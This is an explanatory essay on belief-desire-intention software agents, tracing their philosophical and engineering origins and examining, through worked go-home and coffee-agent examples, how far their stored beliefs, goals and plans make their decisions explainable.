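# Belief-desire-intention agents: why they were regarded as inherently explainable, and why their transparency weakens as they grow

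## What a belief-desire-intention agent is and how it acts

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that stores what it takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve and what it has decided to do. It chooses its actions by matching ready-made plans against this information. Researchers developed the design in the 1980s for machines that must act while the world changes around them. Rao and Georgeff reported in *BDI Agents* (1995) that engineers had applied it to fault diagnosis on the space shuttle, telecommunications networks and simulated air combat, and were testing it for sequencing arrivals at Sydney airport.

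The words "belief", "desire" and "intention" come from ordinary talk about people. Inside the program, a belief is just an entry in a data store, such as "it is raining", and the design works the same way whether or not anyone thinks a program can have a mind. People use these words to give reasons for what they do, so many researchers concluded that one can explain a BDI agent by reading out its beliefs, goals and current plan. Others doubt that this is enough, or that it still works once the program becomes large. Who is right depends on the details of what the program stores and when.

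### Where the design came from

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) distinguishes three perspectives on the BDI model. The philosophical perspective concerns how people plan, the logical one gives beliefs, desires and intentions a precise meaning, and the implementation one turns them into data structures.

The belief-desire-intention model draws on the philosophy of Michael Bratman. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he argued that people are "planning creatures" who often settle in advance what they will do, and that it is a mistake to reduce intentions to certain desires and beliefs, as some philosophers had. His later book, Bratman (1987), treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which shape later reasoning. Someone who intends to go to a meeting, rather than merely wanting to, has settled the question of whether to go, at least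 for now.

Commitment appealed to engineers because an agent saves time by treating a question as settled. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, start from the fact that deliberation is slow and the world may change in the meantime in ways that undermine its assumptions. An agent that has decided to attend a meeting can limit its reasoning about the meeting to how to get there, ignore options that conflict with attending, and plan the rest of the day on the assumption that it will attend. Its plans should therefore be fairly stable. They should also be partial, so that an agent can decide to buy a book and choose later which credit card to use. The designer still has to choose which events can reopen a settled plan. Allowing too many would cancel the savings in reasoning, while allowing too few would leave the agent following plans that no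 longer work.

Bratman and colleagues distinguish two easily confused senses of "plan". The word can mean a recipe in the agent's plan library or a plan the agent has adopted, and only adopted plans are intentions.

The best-known early implementation is the Procedural Reasoning System, which Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, used to control Flakey, a mobile robot at the research institute SRI International. The system had a database of current beliefs, a set of current goals, a set of procedures (called "knowledge areas") for reaching goals or reacting to situations, and a stack of the procedures in progress, which served as its intentions. An interpreter coordinated these parts. Georgeff and Lansky stressed that beliefs, goals and intentions were "explicitly represented", so the system could manipulate and reason about them. They imagined the robot fetching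 tools for an astronaut on a space station. If it cannot bring back a wrench, it is supposed to explain why, so the idea that such a system might explain its behavior was present early on.

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) then expressed these attitudes in formal logic. It models each possible world as a tree that branches toward the future, where each branch is a course of events open to the agent. The agent believes a statement at a given moment if the statement is true in every world it then considers possible. Goals and intentions are defined in the same way, each with its own set of worlds, and intention is as basic as the other two attitudes rather than defined from them. An agent also need not intend everything it believes will follow from what it intends. For example, it can intend to have a tooth filled, and believe that this always brings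 pain, without intending the pain.

A program cannot run directly on that logic, because proving what follows from its beliefs might take unlimited time, and an agent in a changing world has to act in time. Rao and Georgeff therefore made simplifications in their 1995 paper. The belief store holds only plain facts about the current state of the world, without "either-or" or "if-then" statements. Plans describe how to bring about particular states of the world. Intentions are stored as a stack of plans, much like the stack of unfinished procedures that an ordinary program keeps.

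A system specified in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not contain a separate data structure for each. Rao and Georgeff chose to build theirs that way, partly because being able to identify each belief, desire and intention is useful "when the system must communicate with humans or other software agents", and partly because they expected it to make systems easier to build, maintain and verify. Much of the later argument that these agents are explainable depends on that choice.

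The Sydney system shows why an agent needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires. An agent that sequences arriving aircraft gets only scattered wind readings, so it needs a store of beliefs. It has several objectives that may conflict, so it needs desires. The wind may also shift during or just after its calculations. Recomputing the whole sequence at every shift would use up the time available for acting, while following the first sequence regardless would sometimes end in failure. So the agent keeps its chosen sequence as an intention, and gives it up only when it believes that all the aircraft have landed or that the next one has no chance of meeting its assigned time. Someone watching could see the agent's beliefs about the wind change while the landing order stayed the same, and would need to know about the intention to explain why.

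Rao (1996) then tried to narrow the gap between the logics, which treated the three attitudes as logical operators, and the working systems, which had tended to treat them as data structures. The result was AgentSpeak(L), a small programming language with formal rules for how its programs run. Jason, an interpreter for an extended version of the language, made it practical to use and is now among the standard BDI platforms.

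### What the agent stores

*On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) describes an agent that has to get home and has three plans for doing so, an example small enough to follow completely.

| Plan | Usable when | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | a train is imminent | walk to the train station; check that the train is running on time; catch the train; walk home |
| B | it is not raining and the agent has a bicycle | cycle home |
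| C | always | walk to the bus stop; check that the buses are running; catch the bus; walk home |

These three plans are the agent's plan library. A programmer wrote them before the agent started, and in most BDI systems the agent does not invent new ones. Each plan specifies the kind of event it responds to, here the arrival of the goal "go home". The middle column gives the context condition, which the agent's beliefs must satisfy before it may use the plan. The last column gives the plan body, whose steps can be actions, which succeed or fail, or further goals, for which the agent must find plans.

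The belief base holds the facts the agent takes to be true and, on some platforms, rules for inferring more. The agent checks context conditions against the belief base and acts on its contents even if they are wrong or out of date. A goal is a desire the agent is pursuing, either a state to reach or a task to carry out. An intention is a plan the agent has committed to, or a stack of partly executed plans when one plan has called another.

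Goals are less visible in many of these systems than the name "belief-desire-intention" suggests. Winikoff and Cranefield point out that implementations commonly treat a new goal as an event, like a change of belief, and that the key concepts in the code are beliefs, events and plans. To find out what an agent built this way is trying to achieve, a person has to look for the event that triggered its current plan.

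### One execution cycle, with a late train

Suppose the belief base holds three facts: a train is due soon, it is raining, and the agent has a bicycle. The agent then goes through the following steps.

1. An event occurs. Here it is the new goal "go home". It could also come from a sensor, or from a step in another plan.
2. The agent collects the relevant plans, those whose event pattern matches. All three plans are for going home, so all three are relevant.
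3. It tests their context conditions against the belief base, which leaves the applicable plans. A passes because a train is imminent, and C passes because it always does. B fails because of the rain.
4. It selects one applicable plan. Say it takes A, which now becomes its intention.
5. It executes the body of the plan in order. The walk to the station succeeds. The check on the train fails, because the trains are running late, and a plan fails as soon as one of its steps does.
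6. Failure handling begins. The agent tests the context conditions again, leaves out any plan it has already tried for this goal, and selects from what remains. It is still raining, so B is still out. That leaves C, and the agent sets off for the bus stop.

If C had also failed while it was still raining, no applicable plan would have remained and the goal would have failed. If that goal had been a step in a larger plan, the larger plan would then have failed too, and the agent would have looked for an alternative one level up.

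The stores change as follows during the run.

| Moment | Belief base | Intention | Plans tried for this goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal arrives | train imminent; raining; has bicycle | none | none |
| First selection | unchanged | Plan A, first step next | A |
| The check at the station fails | raining; has bicycle; "train imminent" stays unless something deletes it | Plan A, stopped at its second step | A |
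| Second selection | unchanged | Plan C, first step next | A, C |
| The agent is home | whatever it now senses | none | discarded |

The plans don't determine the choice of A over C in step 4. Their conditions show that both the train and the bus were possible, but the table doesn't rank one above the other. BDI platforms differ in how they select among applicable plans, and Winikoff and Cranefield deliberately make no assumption about this. A reader with the whole belief base and plan library could therefore work out why the agent was able to take the train, but would need the platform's selection rule to know why it chose the train over the bus.

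In the version of the cycle that Winikoff and Cranefield set out, the agent switches to the bus because Plan A is on the list of plans already tried, not because it has stopped believing that a train is imminent. Whether the failed check also corrects the belief base depends on how the programmer wrote it. If it does not, the belief base still contains "train imminent" as the agent leaves the station.

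The agent keeps that list only while it is working on the goal, so by the time it reaches its front door, the intention has finished and the list is gone. If the belief base follows the 1995 simplification, it describes only the present. The agent's current data therefore contains little of the answer to a question like "why did you take the bus?" Answering it requires an execution trace, a time-stamped record of the run, which the agent has only if somebody arranged to keep it.

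A second run shows why it matters that the agent tests the conditions afresh. This time no train is imminent and it is raining, so C is the only applicable plan. The agent walks to the bus stop and finds the drivers on strike. Meanwhile the rain has stopped, so B, which was unusable at the start, now passes its test and the agent cycles home. An agent that only went back to its original list of applicable plans would have found nothing left on it and given up. (The condition "has bicycle" does not ask where the bicycle is. The agent is at a bus stop by now, and a more careful programmer would have checked.)

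Agents most commonly respond to a failed plan by trying another, but there are other ways to handle failure. In Jason, a failed plan triggers a failure event, for which the programmer may supply a plan. A short standard pattern reproduces the usual retrying behaviour. Another agent language, 2APL, lets the programmer write rules that turn a failed plan into a different one. Both approaches are more flexible than plain retrying, but they also mean that the reason an agent changes plans may be in application-specific code, so a reader who knows only the general cycle could miss it.

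No version of a BDI agent can take back an action. A planning program that searches for a solution before acting can discard a bad branch, but the BDI agent has already walked to the station, so Plan C has to start from there. The trace of the first run therefore contains both plans: a walk to the station, a failed check, a walk to the bus stop, a successful check, a bus ride and a walk home. Real systems are more complicated because they can have several intentions in progress and interleave their steps.

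### The same example as a tree

The cycle describes what happens over time. A goal-plan tree sets out the options all at once. For the go-home agent it looks like this:

- Goal: go home (one of the plans below must succeed)
  - Plan A, if a train is imminent (every step must succeed, in order)
    - walk to the train station
    - check that the train is on time
    - catch the train
    - walk home
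  - Plan B, if it is not raining and the agent has a bicycle
    - cycle home
  - Plan C, always usable (every step must succeed, in order)
    - walk to the bus stop
    - check that the buses are running
    - catch the bus
    - walk home

Each goal in the tree is an "or" node because the branches below it are alternatives, while each plan is an "and" node because all the branches below it are required. This tree is shallow because every step is a plain action, but a programmer could easily turn "walk to the train station" into a goal with its own plans, one on foot and one by taxi, which would add two levels there. An intention in progress corresponds to a path from the top of the tree to the current step. When a step fails, the agent goes back up to the nearest goal that still has an untried, applicable plan and tries that plan.

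Winikoff and Cranefield drew such trees to count the different runs the trees permit, a number that becomes very large as they grow. To simplify the count, they included only plans that were already applicable and left out the context conditions. Explanations require these conditions, and Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, attaches one to each branch below a goal. He also gives each action a pre-condition (what must hold before it) and a post-condition (what holds after it).

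That definition has five types of branching node. Two are kinds of "and". With *all*, the agent does all the children in any order, and with *seq*, it does them in sequence. The other three are kinds of "or". With *one*, the agent picks any child whose condition holds. With *sone*, it considers the children in a fixed order, so it can pick a child only if the conditions of all the earlier ones are false. With *xone*, the conditions are mutually exclusive, so at most one child is available.

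The three kinds of "or" differ in what counts as a reason for the agent's choice. If the go-home node is of type *one* and the agent takes the bus at the first attempt although a train is imminent, it must have preferred the bus, and an explanation has to mention that preference. If the node is of type *sone*, with the plans in the order A, B, C, the explanation does not involve preference, because the agent can start with the bus only when no train is imminent and the bicycle is ruled out. The two agents might therefore behave identically on a given evening but need different explanations.

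### Transparency, explainability and faithfulness

Arguments about BDI agents often run together three properties that the go-home agent helps to separate.

An agent is transparent to the extent that someone can inspect the internal causes of its decisions. The go-home agent is very transparent when it makes its second selection. The belief base shows the rain, the list of tried plans shows A, and the plan library shows that C is the only option left. An hour later, the agent is much less transparent unless it kept a trace.

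An agent is explainable if a person can get an answer that is both true to the causes of its behavior and understandable. Transparency helps make the answer true, but a printout of every belief, condition and failed step could be accurate and still be useless to someone who only wanted to know why the agent was late. With three plans, the printout is short enough that the difference between transparency and explainability hardly shows.

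A particular explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the action. "I took the bus because the trains were late and it was raining" is faithful to the first run. "I took the bus because it is cheaper" gives a sensible reason, but it is false of this agent, which stores nothing about fares. "I took the bus because it was raining" is harder to classify. The rain was a real cause because it ruled out the bicycle, but a listener would probably not guess that the agent had first walked to the station and found the trains delayed.

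A faithful explanation can also describe bad behaviour. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic-control agent that achieves its goal by turning every signal at a junction green. An accurate account of the agent's reasons would not correct this behaviour, although it might help an engineer find the fault.

The literature uses "transparency" in more than one sense. Rao and Georgeff expected identifiable attitudes to help a system communicate with people, so the benefit comes from the program's structure. Winikoff lists support for transparency among the purposes of an explanation, so users gain transparency by being told something. Evidence for transparency in one sense may not be evidence for it in the other. Winikoff's explanations draw their reasons from the agent's own goals, conditions and choices, but in tests with people, giving the full explanation was worse than giving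 none in some situations.

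## The view that these agents are explainable by construction

Many researchers have held that a BDI agent's design supplies most of what an explanation needs. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes producing an explanation as "straightforward" because the agent deliberates over mental states that it stores as symbols. *In-time Explainability in Multi-Agent Systems* (Alzetta, Giorgini and colleagues) goes further, holding that the agent's reasoning cycle "offers intrinsically a cause-effect explanation regarding its decisions".

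The argument behind these statements has two premises and a conclusion:

1. *The causal premise.* The agent's stored beliefs, goals and plans produce its actions.
2. *The folk-psychology premise.* People explain one another's deliberate actions by citing beliefs and goals. (Folk psychology is the everyday practice of making sense of people in terms of what they think and want.)
3. *The conclusion.* A report of the stored items behind an action is therefore both faithful and understandable.

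The causal premise makes the report faithful and the folk-psychology premise makes it understandable, but neither premise does both. For example, the go-home agent's reason about cheap bus fares is understandable but false.

The argument is attractive because the same entry both guides the agent's choice and explains it. The interpreter tests the entry "it is raining" when it rules out the bicycle, and a person asking why the agent didn't cycle would want to hear the same thing. If someone deleted that entry just before the agent left the station, cycling would become an option again, so the entry affects what the agent can do. A programmer's comment beside the plan, such as "cycling is healthy", could be deleted without changing the agent's behaviour.

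### How people explain actions

The usual support for the second premise is the psychologist Bertram Malle's account of everyday explanation. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, by Malle, Knobe and Nelson, begins with two sentences, one saying that Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well, and the other that she was nervous about the results because she wanted to do well. The same "because" clause gives Anne's reason for choosing to study in the first sentence and the cause of her nervousness, which she did not choose, in the second. People explain behaviour they regard as unintentional by its causes, and usually explain intentional behaviour by the agent's reasons.

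Malle and colleagues define reasons as the contents of mental states, mainly beliefs and desires, in light of which the agent formed an intention to act. Someone who offers a reason assumes that the agent was aware of it. It makes no sense to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped paint her room, although she didn't know that he had helped. The speaker also assumes that the action follows from the reasons by a simple practical logic, which lines up with the parts of a BDI agent:

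| Everyday reasoning | The go-home agent |
|---|---|
| X wanted an outcome | the goal "go home" |
| X believed that an action leads to the outcome | Plan C is listed as a way of going home |
| so X intended the action | Plan C becomes the current intention |

The middle row fits least well. The agent's belief base contains nothing about buses leading home. The programmer knew that they do and filed the plan under the goal of getting home, so an explanation has to treat an entry in the plan library as if it were one of the agent's beliefs. The beliefs the agent does store, such as that it is raining, bear on whether a plan is usable at the moment.

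The everyday distinction between wanting and intending fits the BDI design more closely. Malle's *Folk Theory of Mind* (2005) lists three differences. People can want anything, including other people's actions, but they can intend only their own. Desires typically feed into reasoning, and intentions result from it. Intentions also involve a commitment to act. All three differences have counterparts in a BDI agent's goals and intentions, which is unlikely to be a coincidence because the design draws on Bratman's work.

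The assumption that agents are aware of their reasons also fits BDI agents. Like people, they act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are false. If the go-home agent sets off for a cancelled train, the correct explanation is still that it believed a train was due. An observer who knew only the real timetable would not understand why it set off.

There is reasonable evidence for Malle's account of how people explain human actions, though it does not cover how they explain the actions of artificial agents. An older theory sorted explanations into those that cite the person and those that cite the situation. It predicted that people would explain their own actions by the situation and other people's by personality. Malle's analysis of 173 studies found an average effect close to zero. In six further studies, Malle and colleagues again found no support for the older prediction, but they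 did find the differences their own theory predicted, such as in how often people cite reasons.

People seem to carry the habit over to machines. Malle notes that they apply it to computers and even to triangles moving on a screen. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) reports a more direct test that used 14 driving scenarios and collected more than 1,300 explanations. Participants rated purpose-based explanations as significantly better than counterfactual ones, which describe what would have happened if something had been different. The best predictor of how good and trustworthy they found an explanation was how purposeful it seemed. It made no difference whether they thought a person or a computer was driving.

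This result supports the folk-psychology premise but also shows why it is not enough, because people liked explanations by purpose without checking whether the car's software contained any such purpose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for understanding something as if beliefs and desires governed its behaviour. One can take that stance toward almost any machine. A BDI agent supposedly differs in that people can check the beliefs and goals they attribute to it against its data.

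The premise doesn't cover every way people explain behaviour, either. Sometimes they cite the background to someone's reasons. "Kim didn't vote because she is lazy" doesn't mean that Kim considered her laziness and concluded that she shouldn't vote. Similarly, the go-home agent might arrive late because its programmer never thought of taxis. That could be the most useful explanation, but it isn't in the agent's beliefs or goals. The premise also leaves out accidents. If a robot fetching a wrench drops it because its gripper slipped, the robot's goal explains why it was carrying the wrench but not why it dropped it.

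There is also a philosophical objection to combining the two premises. The causal premise treats a belief as something inside the agent that helps to produce its actions, and the argument works best if ordinary people mean the same thing by "belief". Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, argues that there is no good evidence that they do, and that experiments by Malle and others fit a rival view from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. If Curry is right, a listener could understand "it believed it was raining" without taking it as a report about the program's internals. The report could still be faithful and useful, but understanding it would not be evidence that the listener had understood what caused the action, which matters most to an engineer looking for a fault.

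### Why training came first

Researchers first built self-explaining agents for simulated training, where people practise a job alongside computer-controlled colleagues and opponents. Trainees need to know why those characters acted as they did, and the characters' movements alone don't reveal it. Instructors could explain, but Harbers, Broekens and colleagues point out in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* that this would bring back the shortage of experts that computer-controlled characters were partly meant to solve.

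Training suited this approach in other ways too. The characters stand in for people, so it is natural to explain their behavior as we would a person's. Their tasks are fairly well defined, so a designer can write down the goals and steps in advance. Military exercises usually end with a debriefing, when people want explanations and have time to ask for them. Trainees can also learn from finding out that they misread someone. Sado and colleagues note that people in critical situations often make false assumptions about what others know and want, and that a character could correct these assumptions by disclosing its actual beliefs and goals.

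### The first self-explaining agents

Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, describes Debrief, which answered questions about simulated fighter pilots. The pilots ran on Soar, a system for modelling human thinking with large numbers of condition-action rules. After a mission, the user could select a statement such as "I started using my weapons" and ask for the reason. Debrief worked it out by experiment:

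1. It recalled the situation in which the pilot made the decision, using changes it had recorded at the time.
2. It reran the decision in a copy of that situation, cut off from the flight simulator, to check that the pilot would choose the same action.
3. It removed features of the situation one by one and reran the decision. If the pilot now chose something else, the missing feature had mattered.
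4. It reported the features that mattered, along with actions the pilot might have taken under slightly different circumstances.

Explaining the weapons decision took seven altered reruns, two to establish that the enemy aircraft was relevant and five to find out which facts about it were. One of those facts was that the pilot knew the aircraft was hostile. Debrief could describe or explain 66 types of event, and it learned from each explanation, so similar questions later needed fewer reruns. However, if a pilot acted because something was *not* the case, Debrief might miss that reason unless the programmer had recorded the absence explicitly.

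Debrief, often cited as the ancestor of explainable BDI agents, found a pilot's reasons by repeated experiment rather than by reading out stored ones. It was built in Soar, which deliberately prevents a program from inspecting its own rules. Johnson also thought that explanations based on rule traces tended to fail because they contained too much detail about the implementation and too little about why the system was designed as it was. Harbers and colleagues object that Debrief only worked out what a pilot's beliefs must have been, without access to the actual ones. That seems slightly harsh, because Debrief did record the pilot's internal state, but had to discover which parts of it had made a difference. A BDI plan's context condition specifies those parts, so for a single choice, someone could read from the plan much of what Debrief found by experiment.

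Johnson tried the system with fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve. They found the explanations extremely helpful for checking whether the simulated pilots behaved properly, although Johnson gives no figures. They also kept asking why the simulated pilot *believed* something, so Johnson added that type of question. This is modest evidence for the folk-psychology premise, since the pilots asked about beliefs unprompted.

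*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes Full Spectrum Command, a training game for US Army captains. The player commands about 120 soldiers, and the software breaks each order into smaller tasks. For example, it splits "Clear the building" into securing the perimeter and then assaulting the building, and splits the assault into clearing each floor and each room. As such software grew more complex, players could come to feel that their orders had no real effect, or blame the software for their own mistakes. The developers therefore added a feature called "Explainable AI". During the review after a mission, the player could click on a soldier and choose from a menu of questions about the platoon's task, progress, organisation, casualties and ammunition, which the system answered from a log.

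These soldiers were not BDI agents, but their hierarchy of tasks resembles a goal-plan tree and shows how much such a structure can explain. The system could report that a platoon was clearing a building and had reached the first of two steps. It could not explain why the soldiers had to secure the perimeter before the assault. A designer had chosen that order without recording the reason, so the soldiers followed the steps "by rote", as van Lent and colleagues put it. The causal premise holds here, but the explanation doesn't answer a trainee's most interesting question. Van Lent and colleagues suggested giving the software the basic principles behind the tactics and letting it derive the steps itself, so that it could retrace the derivation when asked.

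Early versions also answered questions about smaller groups of soldiers. The developers removed those answers, partly to keep captains focused on their platoons and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that departed from Army doctrine. The Army's 2003 evaluation of the game did not report on the explanation feature separately, so it does not show whether the remaining answers helped anyone learn.

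Maaike Harbers, Karel van den Bosch and John-Jules Meyer come closest to the argument from two premises in their 2009 and 2010 work on virtual-training agents. They start from Dennett and Malle and conclude that the program must explicitly contain motivations, beliefs and goals. Each of their characters has a main task that divides into subtasks, each with conditions for taking it up. They treat the tasks as goals and the conditions as beliefs, and use the same structure to generate both the behaviour and the explanation. The group used this design for characters in a system for practising firefighting aboard navy ships, for a leading firefighter at a house fire, and for a cook making pancakes. When navy instructors explained the shipboard characters' actions in their own words, Harbers and colleagues could classify every element as a belief or a goal.

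Their version of the view is more careful than the slogan "explainable by construction" suggests. They claim only that the program's explanations should be useful, not that it reasons as people do. They also learned from earlier research on expert systems, which gave advice by applying rules, that designers have to include the information that explanations need, even where the program could act without it. They note that two characters can behave identically but, if their goals are arranged differently, will explain the same action differently. So a designer who cares only about behaviour may well end up with an agent that explains its actions poorly, and no test of its behaviour would reveal this.

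Members of the same group treated the central claim as something to test. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues ask whether useful explanations can be drawn from the current and past contents of an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions alone. They compare this with adding separate knowledge for explanation. The first approach requires no extra model, but its explanations may not be good enough. The second lets the designer refine the explanations but takes more work. On the project page for GOAL, an agent programming language, *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents* also treats the claim as a question. It notes that people explain their actions in terms of beliefs and goals, which these agents use to choose their actions, and asks whether the agents can therefore explain themselves.

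### The contrast with neural networks

The view gained new appeal as neural networks spread. A neural network computes its output from a large set of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Someone with access to the network can print out every weight, but none is labelled with a belief such as "it is raining" or a desire such as "get home", and a reader would have to discover what any pattern among the weights stands for. This is why Sado and colleagues call such systems "black boxes" that lack symbolic interpretation.

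One common way to explain a network's output is to find which input features account for it. For a network that chose the bus, this might show that the rain sensor's reading had a strong influence. That explanation could be true and helpful, but it would not show what goal the network had, if any. A BDI agent represents its goal explicitly, so the goal can be reported. Alzetta and colleagues consider this difference so important that they say safety-critical systems must use symbolic reasoning for decisions and limit machine learning to specific sub-problems. However, they are proposing a research programme and do not test the two kinds of system against each other.

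The contrast with neural networks is real, but part of it depends on the names the programmer chooses. Suppose someone replaced every name in the go-home agent with a code, so that "raining" became "g17". The same stored items would cause the same actions, but a report of them would mean nothing to a passenger. Misleading names are worse. If a delivery robot's belief "safe to cross" is really just a check that no car is within ten metres, then "I crossed because it was safe" is readable and sounds reassuring, but the check would miss a fast car a little further away. This is why Harbers and colleagues' guideline that goals and beliefs should be meaningful matters so much. A network's weights have no names, so the BDI programmer has an advantage, but still has to choose names that accurately describe what the agent stores and checks.

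### How the view is held today

Recent supporters tend to qualify the claim. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, write that designs of this kind "support explainability by design, in principle", and that researchers have recognised this for two decades. Yan and colleagues qualify the folk-psychology premise because existing tools usually build explanations from the workings of a particular agent programming language, which programmers can follow fairly well but other users find much harder. The details of the language can easily obscure the vocabulary of beliefs and goals, so they propose separate explanations for different audiences.

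Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, instead qualify the practical value of the causal premise. They want a BDI agent to make the main decisions for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores, where both workers and the regulator have to trust the system. Such agents use explicit, logic-based techniques, "so they are (relatively) easy to inspect". The comparison is with machine learning, which sets a fairly low standard because neural networks are hard to inspect. On their account, choosing a BDI agent makes explainability easier to achieve, but engineers must still find out what the robot's users need to know and design the system to explain it from the start.

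In a shorter paper with the same title as their earlier one, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) say that explainability is "strongly influenced" by an agent's architecture and programming language, because explanations have to use the concepts these provide. They also suggest extending their approach to agents built on large language models by adding a layer that describes such an agent in terms of beliefs and goals. This would preserve the vocabulary people find natural, but a neural network would still make the decisions, so someone would have to show separately that the described beliefs and goals produced them.

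## How an answer to "why did you do that?" is computed

An agent stores far more beliefs, goals and plans than people want in an explanation, so a program has to select those that explain a particular action. Harbers and colleagues did this with fixed patterns, such as giving the goal behind an action and the beliefs that made the action possible. Michael Winikoff and three co-authors published a general procedure in 2021. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) summarises it, and Winikoff gave it a more compact form in 2026.

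The procedure takes the agent's goal-plan tree, the sequence of actions it performed, a note of which conditions held at each choice, and the action in question. It returns a set of explanatory factors of three kinds:

- D:N, a desire: the agent was pursuing the goal N.
- B:C, a belief: the agent believed that the condition C held.
- V:M<N, a valuing: the agent preferred N to M.

Desires, beliefs and valuings all come from Malle's account of everyday explanation. Malle treats valuings as a separate kind of reason that expresses a positive or negative feeling about an action or its outcome, such as someone's appreciation of snow. In the program, valuings cover only a preference for one available option over another.

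### The coffee agent

Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee at a university and has three ways of getting it.

| Option | Usable when | Steps, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen coffee (poor but free) | a staff card is available | get a staff card; go to the kitchen; get coffee |
| Office coffee (decent and free) | Ann, a colleague, is in her office | go to the office; get a coffee pod; get coffee |
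| Shop coffee (good but expensive) | the agent has money | go to the shop; pay; get coffee |

"Get a staff card" is itself a goal with two options. The agent can get its own card if it has one, or a colleague's if one is available. Both "get coffee" and "get a staff card" are nodes of type *one*, so the agent may pick any usable option. The precondition for using the kitchen machine is that the agent is in the kitchen with a card in hand.

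On this occasion, the agent has its own card, a colleague's card is available, the agent has money, and Ann is not in her office. The agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Someone then asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

### The rules and the six factors

The program applies five rules.

1. *Goals above the action.* It lists the goals above the action in the tree as desires, but skips every "or" node. Winikoff's reason is that "I want to get coffee" tells a listener less than the name of the option the agent chose.
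2. *Preconditions.* It lists what had to be true for the agent to perform this action and each action before it. It leaves out anything that an earlier step was bound to bring about. If the question were about using the kitchen machine, "I was in the kitchen" would drop out because walking there had already ensured it.
3. *Conditions on the path taken.* It lists the condition on the action itself and on every node above it.
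4. *Options ruled out.* At each *one* node above the action, it looks at the options the agent did not take and lists the conditions that failed.
5. *Options available but less preferred.* At the same nodes, it looks for options that the agent could have taken but did not, and adds a valuing for each.

Preconditions and path conditions explain why the agent could act as it did, and the rules about other options explain why it chose to. For the question about the card, they produce six factors.

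| Factor | In English | Rule that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| D:getKitchenCoffee | I wanted to get kitchen coffee | goals above the action |
| B:ownCard | I had my own card | preconditions, and again conditions on the path |
| B:staffCardAvailable | a staff card was available | conditions on the path |
| B:¬AnnInOffice | Ann was not in her office | options ruled out |
| V:getOthersCard<getOwnCard | I preferred my own card to a colleague's | options less preferred, at the choice of card |
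| V:getShopCoffee<getKitchenCoffee | I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | options less preferred, at the choice of coffee |

Two rules produce the belief about the agent's own card, but it appears only once because a set has no duplicates. The tree's "get coffee" and "get a staff card" nodes do not appear as desires because they are "or" nodes.

Producing this list doesn't require anyone to interpret the agent's behaviour, and it takes little computation. *Why Bad Coffee?* reports a linear-time algorithm for the original method and another algorithm that turns the factors into English sentences. Some of the six lines still need to be read with care.

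Calling kitchen coffee a "desire" is slightly imprecise. The agent wanted coffee and chose to get it from the kitchen, so the kitchen option is closer to an intention. A listener might wrongly conclude that the agent likes kitchen coffee.

The agent correctly believed that Ann was absent, and that belief ruled out an option, but it may not have affected the outcome, because the agent might have chosen the kitchen even with Ann at her desk. Johnson's Debrief system would have checked this by putting Ann back in her office and rerunning the decision. Winikoff's rules list the failed condition without that check, so an explanation can include a factor that is true and relevant to the choice but made no difference to it.

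The preference rule relies on the biggest assumption. When an agent takes one usable option and leaves another, the rule attributes the choice to a preference. This is correct if the agent chooses by preference, but if it picked at random among usable options, its explanation would still include a preference it didn't have.

The original method records the reasons for an agent's preferences. It labels each way of getting coffee with its quality, cost and distance, and stores how much each of these matters to the agent. The program can then explain that the agent chose the shop because its coffee was best and quality mattered most. The agent in that version is a visiting academic called Jo, who cares most about quality and would have gone to the shop if Ann had been out. The agent in the 2026 example goes to the kitchen although it has money, so it must rank the options differently, but its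 six factors do not include the reason. Winikoff notes that the labels are easy to add back.

The 2026 version also omits two kinds of factor from the original, "I did this in order to be able to do that later" and "I tried that, but it failed". The second kind matters for the go-home agent, which took the bus after its train plan failed, with "train imminent" still in its belief base. The preference rule alone would report that the agent preferred the bus to the train, although it had tried the train first. The original method avoids this error by excluding failed options from the other rules and reporting them as failed attempts.

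### How "instead of" narrows the answer

Someone who asks about the card probably has an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why X instead of F?", where F, called the foil, is the option the agent did not take. Winikoff treats the foil as a filter. The program still explains X, but removes factors that do not help to explain why the agent did not do F:

- It drops any desire or path condition that comes from a node above both X and F, since it applies equally to both.
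- It keeps the preconditions of X but drops those of earlier actions. Winikoff bases this on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation. A person who asks about X is indicating that X was the first thing that surprised them, so the earlier actions need no explanation.
- It keeps ruled-out options and preferences only from choices on X's side of the tree and from the lowest node above both X and F, where the two paths separate.

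Suppose the question is "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" Both actions lie below "get a staff card", which lies below the kitchen option, so the answer leaves out the desire for kitchen coffee and the condition that a staff card was available. The choice between kitchen, office and shop is above the point where the two paths separate, so the answer also leaves out Ann's absence and the preference about the shop. The remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred that card to a colleague's.

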